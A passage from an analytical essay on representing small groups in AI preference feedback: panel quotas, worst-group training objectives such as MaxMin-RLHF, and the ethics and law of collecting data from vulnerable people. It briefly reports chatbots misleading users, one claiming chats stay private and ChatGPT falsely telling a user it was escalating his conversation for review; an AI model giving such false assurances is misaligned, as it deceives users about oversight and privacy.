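The test favours models trained on representative feedback because a representative panel supplied the constitution. It fairly measures whether a model reflects the public's principles, but Sana and colleagues didn't measure how any model treated a small group. A model trained on an oversampled panel could do worse on this test and still serve such a group better.

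### Three seats out of 145

A 2% group with its own quota has exactly three members on this panel. At the panel's average rate, they would supply about 120 comparisons. A 1% group's quota would be between 1.3 and 1.6 people, which no panel can meet unless the organiser rounds the limits. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population and has no quota would be missing from about 86% of random panels of this size.

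To keep the problem solvable, Sana and colleagues set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so a valid panel could include few or none of them. Members of small groups seem especially likely to give these answers, either because no listed category fits or because they would rather not say which group they belong to. None of the seven attributes covers disability, health or first language.

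A panel can meet every quota and still have the wrong mix within each category. In the example with eight volunteers, suppose young women are a quarter of the population. Every panel is half female and half young, as the quotas require, but young women hold only an eighth of the seats on average. Flanigan and colleagues warn about this combination.

Organisers could set quotas for combinations of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven attributes with two categories each make 128 combinations, almost one for every seat on the panel, and with three categories each they make 2,187. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, imagine a panel that covers every combination of two genders with age, income, education and location, each split into five equal categories. It needs at least 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 people. If one of the five-way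 attributes instead includes a minority of 10%, the minimum rises to 2,500, and for a minority of 1% it would be 25,000. These minimums would give the smallest combinations only one member each.

Setting quotas for only some combinations of traits leaves gaps. For example, *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that quotas for gender and race together, with separate quotas for income, can still miss high-income Black women. Often nobody knows the right quota because, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes, the population share of a complex combination may be unknown.

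Some methods avoid listing combinations. Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 method estimates how likely each person was to volunteer and adjusts for it, so someone half as likely to volunteer gets about twice the chance of selection. Everyone in the population then has nearly the same overall chance of a seat, and every combination is close to proportional on average. The guarantee for a single panel is much weaker. Each quota can be missed by at least as many seats as there are attributes, so with seven attributes a group entitled to three seats might get none.

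*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) proposes representing small groups across a series of panels rather than in every panel. A group with 0.5% of the population would get about seven seats across ten panels of 145. Developers who train new models every few months could rotate their raters in the same way, though any one model might still have no raters from the group.

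A developer using a mirror panel therefore still has to choose which groups it should mirror, but not how much extra influence each group deserves. That choice determines which groups have guaranteed seats. Spada and Peixoto ask who should pick the categories, and whether the list should include political attitudes or even personality types.

### If the developer weights the group back

Weighting can return an oversampled group's influence to its population share. If a developer recruits 18 members of a 2% group instead of 3, each can be given about a sixth of a normal rater's weight. This answers much of the objection from equality. Supporters of the Soft Panel have little reason to object to unequal weights as such, since the Soft Panel also uses them.

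Unequal weights would be harder to defend in a citizens' assembly. Spada and Peixoto argue that reweighting participants' votes would require a fundamental shift in what people accept as legitimate, because an assembly makes decisions and each member's vote counts equally. But PRISM's raters worked alone and made no collective decisions, so their ratings were closer to survey answers, which statisticians routinely weight.

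Weighting does not settle the dispute over which groups to oversample. Developers can build tests or a separate reward model for a group they know well, so the groups they choose to study get a better product. Extra places also attract impostors, because 18 paid places for a small group are a bigger temptation than three. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) examines how much people can improve their chance of selection by misreporting their attributes.

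The deeper disagreement is over whether a group that makes up 2% of the population should have only 2% of the influence when a bad answer would harm it far more than anyone else. Advocates of oversampling can argue that it should have more. A defender of the mirror panel can reply that the public, not a company, should decide how much convenience to give up for other people's safety. A representative panel could make that decision after hearing evidence from an oversampled group. This seems a sensible division of labour, but it works only if a majority is willing to give up some convenience for people unlike themselves.

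A proportional panel also does not guarantee a proportional model. In a small trial with PRISM data and simulated raters, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that the voting rule and the make-up of the panel could each change outcomes substantially, particularly when panel members disagreed. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual methods often favour widely held opinions, and proposes making the model's behaviour itself proportional to the population's views.

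## The case for changing the training objective instead of the sample

Oversampling and mirror panels both change who gives feedback. A third position holds that this choice matters less than what developers do with the answers. Standard training averages everyone's choices, so small groups have little influence on the result. Proponents of this position want developers to keep each group's preferences separate and train the model to better serve the group it serves worst, using the data they already have.

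*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled ratings already follows a rule for combining preferences, though nobody chose that rule openly. Worst-group training at least makes the rule explicit. The survey adds that some of the work on such alternatives is still in preprint and not yet settled practice.

### Why more data in the same proportions doesn't help

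The theory behind this position comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They consider a single reward model that cannot tell who is asking. However much data it receives, it settles on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The distance between that reward and the one that would suit a particular group can't fall below a floor proportional to

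ε(1 − p)

where p is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from everyone else's. A million extra comparisons in the same proportions leave the floor where it was. Moderate oversampling hardly lowers it either. If a developer raises a group's share from 2% to 12.5%, 1 − p drops from 0.98 to 0.875, so the floor falls by only about 11%. This agrees with the earlier pooling example, in which the same increase left the majority's answer on top.

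### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group, then tuning one language model, π, to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r_u(x, y)] is the average reward that group u's model gives to π's answers, and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀. In each round, the language model writes answers, every reward model scores them, and the developer updates the language model to raise the lowest group average. This follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible.

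All the groups in their experiments were simulated. In one experiment, GPT-4 played raters with conflicting tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared tuned versions of Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model, by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to the original model's.

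| Training | Win rate by group A's taste | Win rate by group B's taste |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 mix | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| One reward model, 1:1 mix | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Group B's win rate rose from 45.1% to 60.0%, with about 7 points of the gain coming from balancing the data and about 8 from changing the objective. The MaxMin reward models learned from an even mix of raters, so the fair comparison for the new objective is with the middle row. The test also had only 50 prompts, so chance alone could move a win rate by several points.

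### Raising the weight of the worst-predicted group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO. They add a description of the group to each prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently, and then minimise the largest group loss:

min over π of max over groups g of L_g(π)

L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. A model that gives each response a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69.

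The algorithm gives every group a weight, α, and draws one comparison at a time. When a comparison with loss l comes from group g, which supplied N_g of the N comparisons, the update is

α_g ← α_g × exp(η × (N/N_g) × l)

where η is a step size. The algorithm then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and multiplies the training step for that comparison by α_g × N/N_g. The factor N/N_g compensates small groups for how rarely the algorithm draws them.

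Take the developer with 200 comparisons from a 2% group and 9,800 from everyone else. Let both weights start at 0.5, the step size be 0.01, and the losses be 0.9 for the group and 0.4 for the others. When the algorithm draws a comparison from the group, N/N_g is 50, and the group's weight becomes

0.5 × exp(0.01 × 50 × 0.9) = 0.784

After rescaling, the group has 0.784/1.284, or 61%, of the weight, and everyone else has 39%. For each draw from the group, there are on average 49 draws from everyone else, which together multiply the others' weight by exp(0.2). After these 50 draws, the group has 56% and the others have 44%. If the losses never changed, the group would reach 92% after 500 draws. In practice, its loss falls as the model learns, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

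Ramesh and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The surveys didn't compare model answers, so the researchers created comparisons by pairing each country's most popular answer to a question with another option chosen at random. Their method reduced the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in the paper. Japan had the most data of the five, so a group can be badly served without being small. In the synthetic tests, the method had a smaller advantage over weighting each group by the inverse of its size when the groups differed only in size. Ramesh and colleagues also say the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

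### Who counts as worst off

Neither objective takes account of how many people are in a group. Suppose two groups want opposite answers and care equally about getting them, but the model can't tell the groups apart. The MaxMin solution is to give each answer half the time, whether the smaller group is 40% of users or 2%. With 1,000 users and a 2% group, 10 people gain their preferred answer and 490 lose theirs, compared with always giving the majority's answer. The solution is the same whether a wrong answer would endanger the smaller group's members or merely annoy them.

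It also has to compare rewards between groups, although reward scales have no natural zero. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards could stop that group from ever counting as worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) makes the comparison mathematically well defined by restricting the form of the reward, but this restriction isn't evidence about who is actually worse off.

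Comparing losses avoids that problem, but it favors groups whose members disagree with each other. If a group's members split evenly on every question, its average loss can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. The loss for a group whose members agree 95% of the time can fall to about 0.20. The algorithm will therefore keep moving weight to the divided group even when there is nothing more to learn about it.

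Training only for the worst-scoring group can lower the average score across groups. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares this approach with equal weights and with adaptive weights, which favour badly served groups but never ignore the others. If one group's recent score is 0.6 and another's is 0.8, the adaptive rule gives them weights of 88% and 12%. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model ranked answers to US opinion surveys. Worst-group training gave the worst group a score of 0.294, compared with 0.285 under adaptive weights, but the average across groups was 0.434 instead of 0.499. On most of the other tests, worst-group training did worse on both measures, possibly because it discards what the model could learn from the other groups' rewards. The survey answers were real, but Srewa and colleagues scored the models against another model's predictions of them.

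### When the group has too little data

Mukherjee and colleagues reran Chakraborty's small experiment with film reviews, in which a simulated majority likes positive reviews and a simulated minority likes short ones. They varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. MaxMin served the minority worse as the minority's share shrank, and came close to parity only at about 20%. This is because MaxMin fits each group's reward model to that group's data alone, so the model's error shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons. The share a minority needs therefore depends on the size of the dataset, since the same share of a larger dataset contains more comparisons.

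Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups differ mainly in how much they value the same few traits, such as brevity or correctness. Each group's reward parameters take the form

θ_u = B w_u

The developer learns B, which describes the shared traits, from everyone's comparisons. Only the short list of weights, w_u, is specific to the group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But the size of the whole dataset can't be all that matters for a tiny group, because the developer couldn't estimate the group's weights without any comparisons from it. Still, estimating a few weights takes much less data than estimating a whole reward model.

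They tested both methods on simulated groups, with film reviews and with school maths problems. For the maths problems, most raters wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions. These are the average scores by the minority's own standard:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
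| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep is clearly better for very small groups, but on maths MaxMin overtakes it once the minority supplies 15% of the data. This would be expected if sharing traits helps when data are scarce and hurts when a group has enough data of its own. Neither method gets close to a MaxMin model trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

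In practice, a worst-group objective works best when the group already has a decent amount of data, and a 2% group will have that only if someone oversamples it.

Like any weighting, a worst-group objective increases the influence of the group's 200 comparisons without adding information. After the 50 draws in the worked example, the group has 56% of the influence, so each of its comparisons counts about 63 times as much as one from anyone else. The effective sample size drops from 10,000 to about 625. If three raters supplied those 200 comparisons, each has nearly a fifth of the influence over the model. If the group had 1,250 comparisons and the same 56% of the influence, the effective sample size would be about 3,640.

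Small samples also make it hard to identify the worst-served group. Suppose a model predicts the choices of 20 groups equally well, 65% of the time, and each group provides 200 comparisons. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 59% by chance alone, and a worst-group objective will concentrate on that group even though the model predicts its choices as well as any other group's.

### Treating each group on its own terms

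Some newer methods give up the search for a worst group and adapt training to every group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, by researchers at Apple, modifies a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which shares its initials with Ramesh's method but is unrelated. In GRPO the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the batch's average. The personalised version compares each answer with the past rewards of the user's preference group:

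advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

R is the answer's reward, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards so far. If a hard-to-please group averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that scores 0.4 gets an advantage of 1. In a group that averages 0.8 with the same standard deviation, an answer must score 0.9 to get the same advantage.

In the main test, a model predicted which film a MovieLens user would watch next, so the data came from real people but did not include their judgements of model answers. The researchers grouped users by clustering their profiles. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with ordinary GRPO to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. A rival personalisation method reached 75.3% accuracy but had a gap of 23.2 points, so high average accuracy does not guarantee a small gap.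 The gains disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each cluster of raters. The experiment used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Although the paper calls one group the majority, all three had 20 raters. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting preferences interfere with one another in a single model. It does not show that a large group outweighs a small one. The narrower gap could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 80 test comparisons.

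*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides the strongest guarantees. It uses a measure called distortion, which compares the actual model with the best fixed mix of answers chosen for one group alone. Distortion is the group's average satisfaction with that mix divided by its satisfaction with the model, so 1.25 means the group would be 25% more satisfied with its own mix.

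The algorithm keeps a policy for each group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted blend of those groups' policies. Each comparison updates the policies of all the groups the rater belongs to. The developer doesn't need a separate sample for every combination of groups, such as older people who are blind and speak English as a second language. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

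With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

(b/2) × (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. The limit is 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.07 when b is 4. It rises because perfectly reliable choices carry no information about strength of feeling. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case with one comparison per person. Where a group's members share a favourite answer, though, distortion can approach 1.

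"Enough data" is hard to collect for a rare group because the error term depends on the number of people sampled from that group. With four possible answers, six groups and 95% confidence, the guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst possible result until about 2,300 people have been sampled from a 2% group. The algorithm can perform much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't remove the need to recruit people from rare groups.

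To test it, Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person used in training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learns one policy for everyone. Serving coffee at random scored 1.12, so the single policy served that group worse than random choice did. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds rating explanations of why the sky is blue, and the average distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for the single policy.

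### The need for group labels

Most of these methods require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which adds fairness constraints to reward training, attaches demographic data to every comparison. For Ramesh's and Brodkey's methods, the developer must also know the group of each user who later asks a question. This information is easy enough to collect when the groups are countries, but when the group is people with anorexia, raters must disclose a diagnosis to the developer, and users must disclose it to the chatbot before they can benefit.

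Srewa and colleagues reduce the exposure by leaving the raw comparisons with each group and sending only rewards to a central server. This works better for a country or a clinic than for people who share a condition but have no organisation to hold their data. The Apple researchers recommend letting users see and change the group the system has put them in, or opt out.

MaxMin can instead infer the groups. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters, and repeats. In Chakraborty's test, this procedure sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds, but the test had only two groups, equal in size and with sharply different tastes. Gopinadh's clusters matched the true groups much less closely, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

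Sometimes the groups cannot be recovered from the data. If each anonymous rater makes one comparison and half choose answer A over answer B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may always want A and half always want B. The data look the same in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives formal examples of different user preferences that produce identical comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes proposals for richer feedback, such as a third response option. Repeated choices by the same rater would help too, but a rare group may have only three raters to cluster.

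### Minority or mistake?

A developer with no group labels could give extra weight to the comparisons the model predicts worst. Suppose 5% of all choices are misclicks and members of the 2% group always want the opposite of what other raters want. Among 10,000 comparisons, about 490 misclicks by other raters would look the same as the group's 190 genuine disagreements, so nearly three-quarters of the comparisons given extra weight would be mistakes.

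The opposite policy, treating disagreement as noise, can also harm people with unusual needs. Liu and colleagues describe a common model that gives each rater a single reliability score based on how closely their choices follow a shared reward. A rater with unusual needs can therefore score as poorly as a careless one, as can also happen with the agreement tests used to screen raters. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also needs no group labels, but it protects training against ranking errors rather than neglect of a minority.

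*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* shows the dilemma with real PRISM raters from seven countries. Its method discards comparisons that a general reward model already predicts. It also gives less weight to comparisons that strongly contradict that model, because they may be errors. At the basic setting, if the general model scores the response a rater chose two points below the alternative, the comparison gets a weight of e^−2, or about 0.14.

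A small reward model trained only on the disagreements averaged 46.9% accuracy on each country's choices, compared with 62.1% when trained on all the country's data. Adding the weights and tuning the method raised accuracy to 63.4%, but the tuned version was right on only 28.7% of the choices where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. This may be a sensible compromise for matters of style. But the method would give the strongest disagreements the least weight, and one of those may be the most important record in the dataset, such as when someone with anorexia rejects a popular diet plan.

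Hostile raters make the problem harder, though none of these experiments included any. A clustering algorithm would group a few people who consistently choose abusive answers as if they were a small community with distinctive tastes. MaxMin would then give them their own reward model and, because nobody else shares their preferences, might focus much of the training on satisfying them. A developer could check who is in the cluster, but only by asking for the personal information that label-free training was meant to avoid collecting.

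## The case for collecting less from vulnerable people

Oversampling, mirror panels and worst-group training all depend on people agreeing to supply data, and often to disclose which group they belong to. Because of the demands this places on people, defenders of the fourth position want developers to collect as little data as possible from those who are vulnerable, and sometimes none. A suicidal teenager or someone with anorexia could teach a developer a lot about dangerous answers, but collecting data from them is also more likely to do harm.

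### Consent that is hard to refuse

Consent justifies collection only if people understand what they are agreeing to and can say no. A 12-year-old may not grasp that a company could keep a conversation for years. Illness can distort someone's judgement about the subject of the task, such as when a person relapsing into anorexia is eager to rate diet plans. A person who needs the money for rent may not feel able to turn down the work.

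*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews the ethics of paying online crowds to label data and reports that many people turn to crowdwork because health problems or disability keep them from working outside the home. The disabled raters a developer most wants to recruit may therefore be on the platform because they have few other ways to earn. Surveys cited in the review put median pay at roughly $2 an hour, and 94% of workers in one survey had done work that the client rejected or did not pay for. These figures are several years old, and some projects pay far better. PRISM's 70-minute task would earn a rater $2.33 at $2 an hour and about $33 at the lowest rate in Community Alignment.

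Dependence on the service is another source of pressure. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). If the only way to refuse new data terms is to leave, someone who relies on a chatbot for company will probably accept them. Pressing a feedback button can also share more than a user intends. Anthropic may train on a chat after the user presses one, so a person who marks a dangerous answer as bad may be handing over a conversation they had during a crisis.

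Chatbots also give users false information about who will see their conversations, and users misled in this way cannot give informed consent. When users asked whether their conversations were private, a Character.AI chatbot replied that it would not share them "without your explicit permission", although the company's policy allowed it to transfer personal data if the business was sold. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a user who was misled in the opposite direction. Allan Brooks, who had spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT, wanted to report it to OpenAI, and ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

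### What the task demands

Red-teaming for a vulnerable group means producing the material that endangers it. A tester who wants to know whether a model will help someone hide an eating disorder from their family has to ask it, read the answer and usually try again. Testers who have had an eating disorder will ask better questions than most, but they may also have the most trouble forgetting the answers.

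Díaz and colleagues found that crowdworkers often can't tell in advance whether a job contains disturbing content. Non-disclosure agreements may stop them from discussing it with anyone, even to get support. Much of this evidence comes from content moderation, where people see violent or sexual material all day. It therefore probably overstates the strain of an ordinary comparison task, but it seems a fair guide to the strain of intensive red-teaming.

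People recruited for their identity also face a subtler demand, because they have to draw on their own lives to do the task. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested such a task with 30 crowdworkers and interviewed five of them afterwards. The researchers adjusted recruitment to broaden the mix of gender, ethnicity and ability. Participants described their social identities, then judged the fairness of short texts, marked the words that had influenced them, and explained which parts of their background had mattered.

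The exercise drew out information that a demographic form would miss. People reasoned more slowly, considered other perspectives and acknowledged the limits of their own. The parts of their identity that mattered also changed from text to text. But Arzberger and colleagues also report a tension between this reflection and its emotional demands, including "emotional exposure". They paid £9 an hour, which the platform rated as good. The average participant took 32 minutes, and so earned about £4.80 for explaining how their life shapes their sense of fairness.

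The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often such tasks upset people or how long they stay upset. It also dealt with fairness, a much gentler subject than self-harm.

Weak bargaining power can also distort the data. Díaz and colleagues note that workers tend to see the client as better informed and try to judge ambiguous tasks as the client would. If the client can withhold pay, workers have another reason to do this. A developer who recruits disabled raters to learn their views may instead get their guesses about what the developer thinks.

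### Carrying the burden without the benefit

Oversampling concentrates this burden by design. If a developer raises a 2% group's share of the raters to 12.5%, each member becomes about seven times as likely to be recruited as anyone else. In a small community, requests from different developers add up. Suppose 2,000 people in a country have a rare disease and ten developers each recruit 20 of them for a single round of training. Unless some people volunteer more than once, the developers will recruit a tenth of all patients.

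Screening reaches many more people than the study uses. To recruit 19 members of a 2% group from the general public, a developer has to question about 950 people. If the group is people with anorexia, all 950 have to answer a question about their health, and 931 of them are then sent away.

The group may get nothing in return. If a developer pools the group's data with everyone else's and weights them back to the group's share of the population, the resulting model treats the group no better. Critics call this extraction, because a company takes knowledge that people gained through illness or hardship and uses it in a product they don't own, without fixing the problem they described. Díaz and colleagues add that some platforms give clients full rights over workers' data even when the client rejects the work, so a developer could train on a rater's answers without paying for them.

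This objection is strong against collecting data without a plan for using it, but much weaker against a developer who commits in advance to test the model on the group's questions and delay release if it fails.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

People may also agree to one use of their data and later find it used for another. Two legal disputes over Character.AI in 2026 show how this can happen, though they concern ordinary users rather than recruited raters.

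Kentucky's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had misled consumers by "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune its underlying" language model. According to the law firm FKKS, the complaint also alleges that the company concealed material facts about how it collected and used children's data, and that it failed to obtain parental consent. The training allegation concerns users in general, so it covers minors' chats only to the extent that they were among the reused data.

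The second dispute began when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduced a court notice announcing a sale of "all or substantially all of its assets". These assets included the chats, and a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, linked to internet addresses and to risk scores the company had given users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists and doctors.

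Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was incorporated one day before Character.AI selected it. The firm offered $10 million in cash. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it did not restrict what the buyer could do with the information. It also depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

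Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep running the service and users would keep their accounts. It also said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

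Excluding the minors' accounts met one of the states' main demands, but the exclusion relies on the ages the company has on record. The archive may still contain data from a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult. The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models, since they might derive from data the company had no right to use.

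A company can make a promise about users' data in good faith and still break it because it runs out of money. Character.AI is not the only example. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training models. A developer's red-teaming records from people with eating disorders would also be an asset that could be sold.

### The people who read sensitive chats

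Somebody often has to read what vulnerable people write, to check a red-teaming record or decide if a user is in danger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, a source in the article, used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". Collecting such messages can therefore distress the people who read them as well as those who wrote them, and users who confide in a machine may not expect anyone to read what they write.

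But leaving the messages unread can be worse. OpenAI can warn a parent when a teenager's linked account shows signs of self-harm or disordered eating, after trained reviewers have looked at the case. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test of this system by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. Researchers asked ChatGPT 30 questions from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. Two of the four parent accounts received a warning. No warning concerned eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that topic harmful. The questions were deliberately difficult and the accounts were new, so the test doesn't show how often real teenagers go unnoticed.

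Many users would presumably accept someone reading their chats to protect them, at least when a life is at risk, without wanting those chats kept to train a model. A developer can respect that by keeping safety reviews separate from training data and asking users before moving anything from one to the other.

### What the law allows

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose. Another covers scientific research with safeguards, where EU or national law provides for it. A developer needs an exception to record that a rater has anorexia, and arguably also to record that a person screened for the study does not have it.

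Consent under the GDPR must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The regulation's preamble adds that consent is not a valid basis for processing data when there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and the organization collecting the data. This closely matches the concern about people who depend on that organization. But the GDPR's list of specially protected categories doesn't cover every kind of vulnerability. It leaves out poverty, homelessness and age, though ordinary data protection rules still apply and children get some extra protection.

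The EU's AI Act separately permits providers of high-risk AI systems to process these sensitive categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Article 10(5) of the text adopted in 2024). The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must also limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on passing data to other parties looks hard to reconcile with the usual chain of outside data vendors.

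That permission covers AI systems used in areas such as hiring and education, which normally excludes general chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would extend it to other AI systems and models. Whether a chatbot developer can rely on the permission therefore depends on the amendment. Both the 2024 text and the proposed version allow developers to process data, but neither requires anyone to provide it.

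American rules on research are stricter in some ways but cover much less. For studies involving children that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds, the regulations generally require a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. If a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, an ethics board can normally approve it only if the added risk is minor and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. A study must not offer prisoners benefits so large, compared with life in prison, that they impair the prisoners' ability to weigh the risks. The board reviewing such a study must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners.

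These rules address age, illness and need, but they generally don't apply to a company that pays for its own data collection to improve a product. A university with a federal grant might need months of review before asking 14-year-olds to rate answers about self-harm, while a company could put the same task in an app without that review.

The app would still have to comply with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The act requires an online service to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is aimed at them or knows their age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its rule under the act in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Services now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC has said that training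 AI isn't integral. The act doesn't cover teenagers aged 13 to 17.

Bankruptcy law provides another check, because a court can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on a sale of personal data. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen (2026) announced that Oregon's attorney general had secured one in the Character.AI case. The ombudsman advises on what should happen to chats that people wrote years earlier.

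### The harm of leaving people out

Drug regulators have tried to protect people by excluding them from research. In 1977, after thalidomide and other drugs taken during pregnancy had caused serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. The guidance covered even women who were single, used contraception or did not intend to have children. In 1993, the FDA withdrew this restriction and Congress required publicly funded clinical research to include women.

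Women kept taking the drugs in the meantime. In 2001 the US General Accounting Office examined ten prescription drugs that companies had withdrawn since 1997, and found that eight had posed greater health risks to women than to men. Doctors had prescribed some of the eight more often to women, so missing trial data can't explain the whole pattern. In 2013, two decades after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the FDA halved the recommended starting dose for women because they clear the drug from the body more slowly than men do.

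Similarly, leaving people out of AI feedback data does not protect them from harm. People with anorexia already ask chatbots about food. If a developer never learns which answers hurt them, they are still being experimented on, but without consent, supervision or any record of the results. This seems to me the decisive objection to collecting nothing.

Collecting more feedback from vulnerable people isn't always better. A drug trial has a protocol, an ethics board and rules for stopping, and most preference datasets have nothing comparable. A trial of how women absorb a drug also has to include women, whereas clinicians or carers might be able to answer some questions about a chatbot in place of vulnerable users.

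Recruiting more people from a vulnerable group also brings diminishing returns. The burden on the group grows in proportion to the number of people recruited, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent judgements. In the earlier example, the first 16 extra raters cut the standard error by 2.1 percentage points, while the next 56 would cut it by only another 0.7. In red-teaming, if each tester has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular failure, ten testers will find it 89% of the time and twenty will find it 99% of the time. The second ten go through the same experience as the first for much less gain. A developer who takes both harms seriously will stop recruiting once it has enough people to learn what it needs to know.

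### Better terms of consent

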